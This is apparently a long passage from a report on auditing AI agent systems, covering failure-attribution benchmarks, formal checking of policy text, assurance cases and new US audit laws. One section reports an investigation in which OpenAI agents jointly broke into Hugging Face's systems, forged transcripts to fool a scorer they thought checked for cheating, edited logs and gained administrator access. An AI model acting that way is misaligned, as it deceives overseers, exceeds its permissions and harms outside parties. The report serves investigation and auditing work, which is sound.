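The first benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. In its tests, language models read the whole record at once, one step at a time, or in halves to narrow the search. At best, these methods named the right agent in a little over half the cases. They did much worse on the exact step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts. Runs in the shorter part average about nine steps, so a blind guess would be right roughly one time in nine.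 Scores can also mislead because the labelled steps tend to fall in certain positions, so *Structural Baselines Matter* measures how much a method improves on guessing by position alone.

Later methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an approach that first removes irrelevant detail from the record, then passes the remaining candidates to an existing method. It reports that the best combination identified the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 50.0%.

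*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces a failed run backwards from its final result, following handoffs between agents and recurring numbers or phrases. It then gives a language model the linked steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. In each test on Who&When and LongRCA (1,140 runs averaging 156 steps), it found the exact step where the run went wrong more often than the best competing method, by 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points, and used 66–90% fewer tokens. The token saving is more convincing than the accuracy gain, which is small and, with one of the models on LongRCA, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 5.53 points. On Who&When, the methods were given the right answer to the original task, which an investigator of a real failure may not have.

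Researchers now build larger collections by inserting errors on purpose. Who&When Pro has 12,326 such runs, according to *CatchBench* (2026). The labels for inserted errors are known to be correct, though these errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution for single agents on this benchmark nearly solved and tests only on runs with several agents. Some of the mistakes models still make in attribution may be disagreements about labelling. *AgentAtlas* (2026) finds that models often come within one step of the labelled step, perhaps because they pick the step where the error shows instead of the decision that caused it.

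Tools that miss the exact step about half the time are good enough to show a person where to look first, but not to assign blame. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, a system that has a language model write down conditions a correct run should satisfy, then tests each step against them. The insurer's written contracts already supply many of these conditions. The insurer can then test a suspected step by correcting it and rerunning the steps that follow, provided that the log kept the inputs.

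### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them left over 70,000 messages and files for one another on a shared internal service. About 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their evidence and access in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcripts did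 not include times for individual actions. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

The auditors first had to find out how many transcripts were missing. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript, though OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the auditors matched 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor who receives a selection of records can use this test if a second record of the same events exists.

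They dated the actions by finding moments when the time appeared in something an agent received, such as a website's reply, and estimating the times in between. They checked the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to cluster, so estimates for stretches without any are probably less accurate than these figures.

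The investigators followed chains of instructions by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agent runs had at some point received work that led back to that agent.

Agents also forged parts of at least 96 transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts for signs of cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler forgeries. Agents also edited log files they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded.

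The investigators also do not know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They could not rule out that agents had altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The records proposed earlier in this section would have answered many of these questions or saved the work of reconstruction.

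| What the investigators had to infer or leave open | Record that would have shown it |
|---|---|
| When each action took place | A time stamped on every tool call by the server |
| Which agent wrote a message | A key issued to each agent at launch |
| Whether the command in a transcript really ran | A second record, made outside the machine that the agent could alter |
| What agents did before a reset erased part of their transcript | Entries copied to outside storage as they happen |
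| Whether anyone had altered the message board | Its latest hash, sent outside at short intervals |
| Why so many agents stopped at once | A log of each stop and its cause |

The agents ran into the identity problem themselves. On 13 July, one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Another noted in its reasoning that on the board "names can be posted by anyone". Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. But the only link between a key and an agent was the agent's own first claim, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

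Even with better records, there would have been too much material for people to read. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The model missed a large amount of data for an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected any, a point that Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) also stresses.

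An investigator can at least measure how much the model misses by inserting known events, such as a forged command or a hidden instruction, into copies of the transcripts and counting how many it reports. It also makes sense to use a model from a different developer than the one under investigation. The search for forged commands in the OpenAI transcripts missed some, including those of the agent that had started the message board.

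## Turning written rules and expert knowledge into checkable form

The insurer's log can show which version of the policy an agent read, but not whether the agent applied it correctly. The policy is written in English, which a solver cannot work with. It is an example of informal knowledge, which exists only in ordinary language or in experts' judgement. Other examples are laws, scientific papers and a loss adjuster's intuition about damp walls.

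There are three different things to check about such knowledge:

- Whether an answer follows from the text. A chatbot tells a customer that the policy covers her claim, and the insurer wants to know if it does.
- Whether the text is consistent. Suppose one clause refuses burst-pipe claims on homes left empty for more than 30 days, while another promises cover for holiday homes all winter. A holiday home left empty for 45 days from mid-December falls under both.
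- Whether the text is true. A claim form states that the owner slept at home on 20 January, or a paper states that patients recover in five days.

Once someone has translated the text into logic, a solver can usually settle the first two, but not the third, because false statements can be consistent with one another. If two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the solver can't determine which. Its answers also apply only to the translation, so they are unreliable if the translation is wrong.

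### The empty home and the one-night visit

Suppose the insurer's policy contains this clause: "burst-pipe damage is covered unless the home was empty for more than 30 days". Two people translate it independently. One takes "empty" to mean that nobody slept there, and the other that nobody lived there. Let *slept* be the number of days since anyone last slept in the home, and *lived* the number of days since anyone last lived in it. For a burst pipe, the two translations are:

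(1) the policy pays exactly when slept ≤ 30;

(2) the policy pays exactly when lived ≤ 30.

Anyone who lives in a home also sleeps there, so slept ≤ lived. The solver looks for two numbers that satisfy this condition but give different answers under (1) and (2). It might return slept = 21 and lived = 40. These values would fit a case where a family moves out on 1 January, the owner comes back for one night on 20 January, and the pipe bursts on 10 February. The insurer pays under the first translation and refuses under the second.

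A person has to decide whether the visit counts, and the answer depends on what the clause is for. If the insurer wants somebody to notice leaks, an overnight visit probably should count. But so should weekly pipe checks by a neighbour who never sleeps there, and neither translation allows for that. If the insurer wants to exclude second homes, the visit shouldn't count. The insurer can reword the clause for new customers, but it can't simply pick its preferred reading for existing ones, because English law gives an ambiguous term in a consumer contract the meaning that favours the consumer.

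The translator must also choose how to read "unless". Read strictly, the clause requires the insurer to pay if the home was not empty, but leaves open whether it must pay if the home was empty. The insurer surely means that it won't pay in that case, and both translations include this with the words "exactly when". Without those words, the solver cannot show that a refusal follows from the clause.

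### Translating a document and checking the result

Autoformalisation is the translation of natural language into formal logic by a machine. A typical system works like this:

1. It splits the document into short passages.
2. For each passage, a language model lists the concepts as variables, each with a type and a description.
3. The model writes the rules as formulas that use those variables.
4. A program rejects malformed formulas, and the model tries again.
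5. The system merges variables that stand for the same thing in different passages.
6. People or programs check whether the formulas mean what the text means.

A mistake in step 5 can hide a contradiction. If one clause uses `daysEmpty`, another uses `daysUnoccupied`, and the system treats them as unrelated, the solver will not detect the conflict between the two clauses.

For step 6, *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a round trip. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into logic again without seeing the original. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, another model call looks for the first step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step.

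They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. To see whether the check detects real errors, they used a separate, smaller model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. Rules that still failed the check after repair showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. The check is therefore informative, though this evidence depends on another model's measurement of drift.

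Passing the check doesn't prove that a translation is right. If the first step turns "empty" into "nobody slept there", the English version will have that meaning and the last step will reproduce the same formula. The two formulas then match, but the ambiguity in the original has disappeared without anyone deciding how to resolve it.

Another check is to translate the same sentence several times and group the logically equivalent results. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) find in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* that when most translations fall into one group, that group is probably right. When the translations are spread over many groups, the largest group is unreliable, so the system can discard the example or try to combine the leading candidates.

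### Accuracy on legal and policy text

Hou and colleagues used such groups to train a small model with about 7 billion parameters, then tested it on FOLIO, a benchmark of general reasoning problems with reference translations. The trained model produced a formula equivalent to the reference on the first attempt in 44% of cases, up from 16% before training, and within ten attempts in 55%. Larger and newer models would presumably do better, but FOLIO's sentences are simpler than those in most contracts.

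Studies of legal text measure different things, so no comparable single figure exists. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate the data-breach laws of 13 American states into Python. Nearly all the programs compiled, though this doesn't show that they represent the law correctly. The model also identified most attributes of the provisions, with strong precision and recall.

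*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to the insurer's problem. Language models wrote rules for parts of a student health insurance plan, and the experiment tested these against rules experts had already written. The experts had also supplied the definition of a claim and many helper rules, so the models didn't have to invent the vocabulary, a common source of mistakes. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) cites a study of European data protection law in which most failures came from the choice of concepts and few from faulty logic.

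Rules that involve time or priority are also hard to translate. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a model translating traffic rules tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a plain prohibition, under which a driver could never move off. The model captured many exceptions that began with "unless", but did not reliably record which rule prevails when two conflict, as when an emergency rule overrides an ordinary one.

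Even experts rarely produce the same translation. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), three experienced people independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. At most 10% of their terms and none of their rules matched exactly. When different wordings with the same meaning were counted as matches, they agreed on about half the terms but only 3% of the rules. A model's score against one expert's translation therefore partly measures whether the model happened to make the same choices as that expert. Only a court can say which interpretation is authoritative, and it does so only for provisions disputed before it.

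*Know Your Limits* (2026) calls autoformalisation the main bottleneck in legal reasoning with solvers. None of these studies tests scientific papers, so their results may not carry over to science.

### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

AWS has sold a service of this kind since August 2025. A company uploads a policy document, and the service turns it into rules roughly as described above. For the empty-home clause, with "empty" read as "nobody slept there", the result might be:

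```
(=> (and burstPipe (<= daysSinceSlept 30)) covered)
(=> (and burstPipe (> daysSinceSlept 30)) (not covered))
```

The symbol `=>` means "if … then". According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service also produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document. Staff who don't read logic can use this report to review the rules, though they may have a lot to read. In one of Amazon's experiments, a 274-page document became 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables.

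To test a chatbot's answer, several language models separately translate the customer's question and the chatbot's reply into premises and a claim. A solver then checks the premises and claim against the rules. The table gives invented examples, all about a burst pipe, in which the chatbot replies "Yes, you are covered".

| What the customer says | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody had slept there for 21 days." | Valid | The reply follows from the rules |
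| "Nobody had slept there for 40 days." | Invalid | The reply contradicts the rules |
| "I was away at the time." | Satisfiable | The reply may be right or wrong, depending on how long the home was empty |
| "Nobody had slept there for 40 days, but I stayed last week." | Impossible | The customer's own statements conflict |

If the models' translations differ too much, the service reports an ambiguity and gives a case that shows the difference, much as the solver did with the one-night visit.

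According to AWS's documentation, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation may contain errors. A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim an extension. The service might return "valid" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service returns its findings but doesn't block anything, so the insurer's own software has to act on them.

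### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced Automated Reasoning checks without defining "verification accuracy". Three months later, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

The paper on the service suggests a different meaning. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, aim for at least 99% "soundness", which they define as

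1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions).

The test ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. In the strictest setting, where all three translations must agree, the service approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. This measure doesn't penalize rejecting correct answers, so a service that rejected every answer would have scored 100%.

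The service approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 decisions, or 14.9%. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The advertised 99% probably refers to soundness rather than the share of correct answers that the service recognises.

| | Automated Reasoning checks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 | 622 of 1,131 |
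| Wrong answers approved | 10 of 558 | 49 of 558 |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.3% |

The service approved about a fifth as many wrong answers as a language model alone, but each approval was only slightly more reliable than one from the model.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day mainly wants to know how often a customer will receive a wrong approval. The chatbot can revise a rejected answer using the solver's feedback, or pass the question to a member of staff. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the service itself judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show that they were correct. The test set is not public, and the researchers, nearly all of them at AWS, made its wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting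 a condition. Real chatbots may make other mistakes.

Human review improved the results. After reviewers spent several hours on the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, the service approved 45.5% of the correct answers in a 62-question test, up from 25%, and none of the wrong ones, down from two. The reviewers had not used about a third of the questions in their work. They also found gaps in the policy. For example, passengers may get a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether those who took the delayed flight qualify.

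AWS has since automated part of this work. *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a tool that examines failed tests and proposes changes to the rules, which the user must approve. Because the proposed changes depend on the tests, someone who knows the policy should write the tests. The same source also limits the 99% claim to "unambiguous translations".

### Laws written directly as code

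The Ryanair document also contains exceptions, which plain if-then rules handle badly. It begins by saying that passengers who don't travel get no refund if the flight operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The service turned the general statement and the exceptions into two separate rules, so for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, one rule grants the refund and the other refuses it.

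Catala, a programming language designed for laws, has this pattern built in. Its author writes a general rule and marks other rules as exceptions to it:

- General rule: no refund if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel.
- Exception: a refund if the airline denied boarding.

The exception takes precedence whenever its condition holds. If two unranked exceptions apply at once, the program stops with an error, so somebody has to find out which should prevail.

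Each piece of Catala code corresponds to one paragraph of the law, so a lawyer can compare the two side by side and it is clear which code to change after an amendment. *Catala* (2021) reports that the language could express complicated sections of American tax law and the calculation of French family benefits. A Catala program computes what a person is entitled to, while Amazon's service checks a sentence that a chatbot has already written.

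With Catala, people do the translation, which takes more work than uploading a document but gives every interpretive choice an identifiable author. People make mistakes too, and *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a testing tool for Catala, calls faithful translation of law into code error-prone. The tool explores the different paths through a program. It produced hundreds of thousands of test cases for real French and American laws in less than seven hours of computing time, but someone still has to know the right benefit in a given case.

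Such tools may be most useful before a law passes, when legislators can still reword a clause that turns out to have two meanings. The insurer can reword its own policy at any renewal.

### Checking a scientific model for consistency

A policy's writers and the courts can settle what it means, but no such authority can make a scientific model correct. For fields such as epidemiology, climate and economics, Ammann therefore suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". This means making a model's assumptions explicit and checking that its conclusions agree with them and with each other.

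Her thesis gives no worked example, but a simple version of the epidemic model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927 will serve. It divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Each day, βSI/N people catch the disease and γI recover. The number infected therefore grows as long as

S/N > γ/β.

Suppose an infection lasts five days on average, so γ = 0.2, and β = 0.3. Infections then grow while more than two thirds of the population is susceptible. A checker can test claims against this model. If a report says that vaccinating a quarter of the population in advance would prevent an epidemic, it contradicts the model, because 75% would still be susceptible.

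The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, that recovered people stay immune, and that nobody enters or leaves the population. In a published paper, such assumptions may be scattered through the text or missing. In a formal version, each would be a separate entry with its source, such as the hospital study behind the figure of five days. This record of sources is called the model's provenance. If the hospital study is retracted, a search finds every conclusion that depends on it.

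Versions matter because several teams may change a model at once. Suppose one team extends the infectious period from five days to eight. Another team works on a chapter that assumes each patient infects 1.5 others at the start, which the model calculates as β (0.3) times the infectious period. Ordinary version-control software would accept both edits because they are in different files. But 0.3 × 8 is 2.4, so the combined model contradicts itself. Ammann wants the software to store models as structured objects instead of text, so that it can report which constraint a failed merge violates. It should also keep abandoned versions, so that a reviewer can see what the teams tried.

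Experts often can't justify a single probability. Suppose they put the chance that immunity lasts all winter at somewhere between 60% and 90%. If it lasts, hospitals have a 95% chance of coping, and if it fades, 50%. Writing q for the chance that immunity lasts, the overall chance of coping is

0.95q + 0.5(1 − q),

which runs from 77% at q = 0.6 to 90.5% at q = 0.9. A briefing that promises 95% is inconsistent with the experts' stated views. One that says 85% is consistent but may still be wrong. Ammann wants the toolkit to handle both ordinary probabilities and this deeper kind of uncertainty, often called Knightian, in which no single probability is justified.

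Consistency is a much weaker guarantee than correctness. The model is consistent even though it assumes even mixing, which is false for every real population. New data can still expose a problem. If infections fall while 80% of people remain susceptible, the data, the parameters or an assumption must be wrong. This work is still mostly a research plan. Ammann's reading list includes CatColab, the Topos Institute's shared workspace for formal models, but her thesis reports no results on a scientific model. Her programme is due to end in late 2027.

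### Words that resist definition

Many lawyers would object to turning legal rules into checkable form. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a general word has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, which he called open texture. Drafters often rely on this, writing "reasonable distance" or "due care" so that courts can decide unforeseen cases justly. A translation that replaces "reasonable" with a fixed distance of 20 metres therefore changes the law.

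Language models can make ambiguity in written rules harder to notice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, an American judge who consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. The paper argues that asking whether the model can be relied on for the right answer, as critics usually do, presupposes a single right answer, and that a better model would not fix this problem.

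Expert judgement is similarly difficult to put into checkable form. A loss adjuster may recognise a slow leak from the stains on a wall without being able to state the rule she uses. If someone presses her for one, she may offer a rule she doesn't follow.

These objections are strong against a full translation but weaker against a partial one, which leaves the difficult word as an input. Under the insurer's rule, a claim might qualify if somebody slept in the home in the past 30 days and the damage was sudden, where "sudden" is a yes or no that the adjuster enters under her own name. The solver then checks everything except her judgement. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) divides the work this way for confidentiality agreements (the system is unrelated to the agent checker of the same name). A language model answers small questions about a contract using quoted evidence, and fixed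 rules determine whether the answers comply with company policy. The model can still misread a clause, but a reviewer can see which question it got wrong.

Formalising a text can also reveal disagreements that readers had missed. Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find the smallest sets of facts on which two versions gave different answers. Another model turned some of these sets of facts into short stories for a lawyer to judge. Versions with similar structures still gave different answers in many cases. The models' versions were evenly split on whether Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, prohibits police from using a system that sorts people by race based on biometric data. Legal commentators disagree on the same point.

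This is the best evidence that translation can be useful even when nobody can say which translation is right. But the method relies on a language model to decide which concepts in two versions correspond, and Vernie and Grabmair could test only whether the model did so consistently. The method also can't detect a reading that a court would reject if all nine models share it.

*Know Your Limits* proposes showing lawyers the smallest changes that would remove a contradiction within a text. For the holiday home left empty for 45 days, the insurer could drop the 30-day exclusion, drop the promise of winter cover, or find that the home isn't a holiday home. Choosing among these is a much narrower question for its lawyer than whether the policy is clear.

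The evidence supports translating rules about deadlines, amounts and eligibility if someone who knows the subject reviews the result. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a similar list of suitable legal tasks. Models mistranslate so often, and experts differ so much, that the evidence doesn't justify trusting rules generated from a policy without expert review. The insurer could start with the 30-day limit and the £1,000 threshold, leave "sudden" to its adjusters, and decide how to treat the one-night visit before a claim depends on it.

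## Combining the evidence and submitting it to outside auditors

The insurer now has a solver's answer about its payment rules, several Lean proofs, attestation reports and a tamper-evident log. None of them shows by itself that the service makes no unapproved payment above £1,000. The solver analysed the rules but not the machine that applies them, and an attestation identifies a program without showing that it is correct. An assurance case connects these pieces in one argument, so a reader can see what each contributes and where the gaps are.

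The best-known kind of assurance case is the safety case, which argues that a system is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on those models, such as the insurer, but the same structure suits them.

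### A short case for the payment limit

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that justifies a claim. The argument leads from the evidence to smaller claims, and from those to a top claim. A useful case also lists its assumptions and any unresolved doubts.

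The insurer's top claim is that no payment takes the total paid on a customer's claim above £1,000 unless a person has approved a total at least that high. Five smaller claims support it. We call them "links" to avoid confusion with insurance claims.

| Link | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: given the true totals, the rules refuse every payment that would break the limit | The solver finds no such payment, and a Lean proof covers the translation from Cedar | Proof |
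| Engine: the Rust program at the gateway decides every request as the Lean model of Cedar does | Comparison of the two on random requests | Tests only |
| Totals: the gateway reads the true amounts paid and approved | Proof about the program that updates them, and signed approvals | Proof and records |
| Version: the gateway runs these rules and programs | Attestation report and hashes | Attestation |
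| Route: no payment reaches the bank except through the gateway | The bank's list of valid keys, and a daily match of bank statements with the log | Records |

Suppose a payment broke the limit. It must have gone through the gateway, because there is no other route. The gateway was running the approved programs and read the true totals. The engine gives the same decision as the Lean model, and in that model the rules refuse the payment, so the payment cannot have happened. This reasoning depends on all five links. If one of them fails, the top claim may still be true, but the case no longer gives a reason to believe it.

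The case assumes that the solver, the compilers and the chip makers' keys are sound, and that only staff can sign approvals. It doesn't rule out that an attacker could steal a manager's signing key and approve payments in her name, or that a tired reviewer may approve a payment without reading the file. The tired reviewer wouldn't make the top claim false, since a person did approve the payment, but the insurer's directors may have expected reviewers to read the file first.

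Nothing here depends on the language model behaving well. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designs like this, in which simpler, conventionally built components guard the AI and the assurance case relies on the AI as little as possible. They consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

### How the doubts add up

Suppose the insurer is 99% sure of each link. If the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. In practice, links are rarely independent. An engineer who misunderstood the payment system, for example, may have made related mistakes in the rules, the update program and the gateway's settings. Even without independence, the chance that at least one link fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 5 × 1%, so the chance that all five hold is at least 95%. It is 95% if no two links ever fail together, and 99% if all five always fail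 together.

The probability that all five links hold can't be higher than that of the least certain link, because all five hold only when that one does. If the insurer is 90% sure of the engine link and 99% sure of each of the others, and the links are independent, it can be about 86% sure that all five hold.

| Change to the evidence | Chance that all five links hold |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
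| A perfect proof makes the rules link certain | 87.3% |
| Better evidence raises the engine link to 99% | 95.1% |

Even if proofs made the other four links certain, confidence in the whole chain would reach only 90%. The insurer should therefore spend its next month on the engine, although another proof about the rules might look more impressive.

A backup can strengthen a weak link. For example, a second program, written by a different team, could check every payment against the limit. As with proof kernels, the backup helps much less if both programs have the same fault.

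The percentages are mostly judgements. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that the methods can give implausible results. The arithmetic is useful for finding where more work would help, but an auditor should not treat a final "95.1%" as a measurement.

### What tests can add

Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for how much confidence tests can justify. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about one half. The same rule holds for requests instead of hours if every failure rate between 0 and 1 is assumed to be equally likely at the start. After n correct answers, the chance of n more is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is almost exactly 1/2 when n is a million. Engineers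 relying on testing alone would have to run a system for about 115,000 years to support aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Other reasons to trust the system reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the insurer has studied how AWS builds the engine and is 95% confident that it contains no relevant fault. If there is a fault, let p be the chance that it causes an error on any one request. After n correct answers, the chance of 10n more is

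(0.95 + 0.05(1 − p)^(11n)) / (0.95 + 0.05(1 − p)^n).

The insurer doesn't know p, so it uses the value of p that gives the lowest result, about 96.4%. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. Without tests, the lowest result would have been 95%, so nearly all the confidence comes from studying the design.

The calculation is valid only if the test requests resemble the requests the system will receive. Random requests may not resemble the insurer's, and no sample resembles requests chosen by an attacker. The tester also has to know the right answer to each request, which is easier here because the Lean model supplies it.

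Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest extending a system's use in stages, with each failure-free period supporting a somewhat larger claim about the next period. The insurer could start with a low daily cap on payments and raise it gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby accept Philip Koopman's criticism that staged release is unsound when it rests on experience alone, and that even a sound version exposes early users to more risk.

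### An auditor's procedure

An outside auditor should treat the case as a set of statements to disprove. For the insurer, she might proceed like this:

1. Fix the scope. She writes down the top claim, the service it concerns and the period under review.
2. Confirm that the evidence concerns the deployed version. She requests a fresh attestation from the live gateway and compares its hashes with those of the files that the proofs and tests cover.
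3. Reproduce the proofs. She reads the theorems and their definitions, then reruns the solver and the proof checkers on her own machine.
4. Sample the records. She starts from the bank's statements, because the insurer's log wouldn't include a payment that bypassed the gateway. A program can match every payment with a log entry. She then picks 300 approvals at random and asks the people named whether they gave them. If all 300 did, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approvals are false.
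5. Challenge the assumptions. She looks for old bank passwords, tries to pay by another route, and hires someone to try to steal a signing key.
6. Report the exclusions. For this audit they include forged invoices, wrongful refusals and the quality of the reviewers' decisions.
7. Set what triggers a new audit. Examples are a change to the rules, the engine, the update program or access to the bank, a serious bug in the solver or a proof kernel, and a payment that nobody can explain. She also sets a date by which a new audit is due in any case.

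A new language model isn't on the list of triggers, but it would make most of the evidence out of date if the top claim were that the agents assess 99% of claims correctly.

The payment limit would be poorly suited to an audit from outside. The auditor could submit false claims and watch for an unapproved payment, which would disprove the top claim, but she would learn little from a hundred refusals about an old script with a bank password. The table compares what she could establish with more access.

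| Access | What she can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the service answers the requests she sends | Other requests, other routes to the bank, and whether customers get the same software |
| Internal records too | Which payments and approvals the insurer recorded, and which versions it recorded as running | Whether the records are complete and genuine, and how the software behaves in cases that have not arisen |
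| Weights and code too | Whether the proofs hold for this code, and what past requests give when repeated | What really ran in the past if records are missing, and whether the model is safe in general |

To check the payment limit, the auditor needs code and records but not the model's weights, which she would need to look for hidden behaviour in the model. She should also choose the records herself, because a client's selection can leave out a great deal, as OpenAI's first set of transcripts did in the Hugging Face investigation.

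### What laws require and companies promise

The insurer would probably commission such an audit voluntarily, because the new American laws on AI safety audits bind only the largest developers, if anyone. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, applies its main duties only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check every year that they comply with it. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that state authorities receive the full reports and the public gets redacted summaries.

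The auditor therefore measures each developer against a framework that the developer wrote. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, a technology industry group, objects that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. That addresses whether there would be enough auditors, but not TechNet's objection that their determinations would be subjective. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless supported the bill, which allows penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

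On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to check AI systems for compliance with state law, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Their reports must cover the scope, the results, the remedies for any deficiencies and the limits of the audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation.

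An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant to an injured person's lawsuit but doesn't decide it. In August, legislators also removed a planned commission and the duty to develop state safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes.

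California then moved back towards the stricter version in response to events. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom referred to agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register of auditors.

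In November a California state report recommended making independent verification compulsory, though its proposals have no legal force until legislators act. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set the baseline standards and that verification would continue through training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would get "sufficient access" to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. "Sufficient access" could mean anything from a user login to the model weights, so the law's value would depend on how legislators define it.

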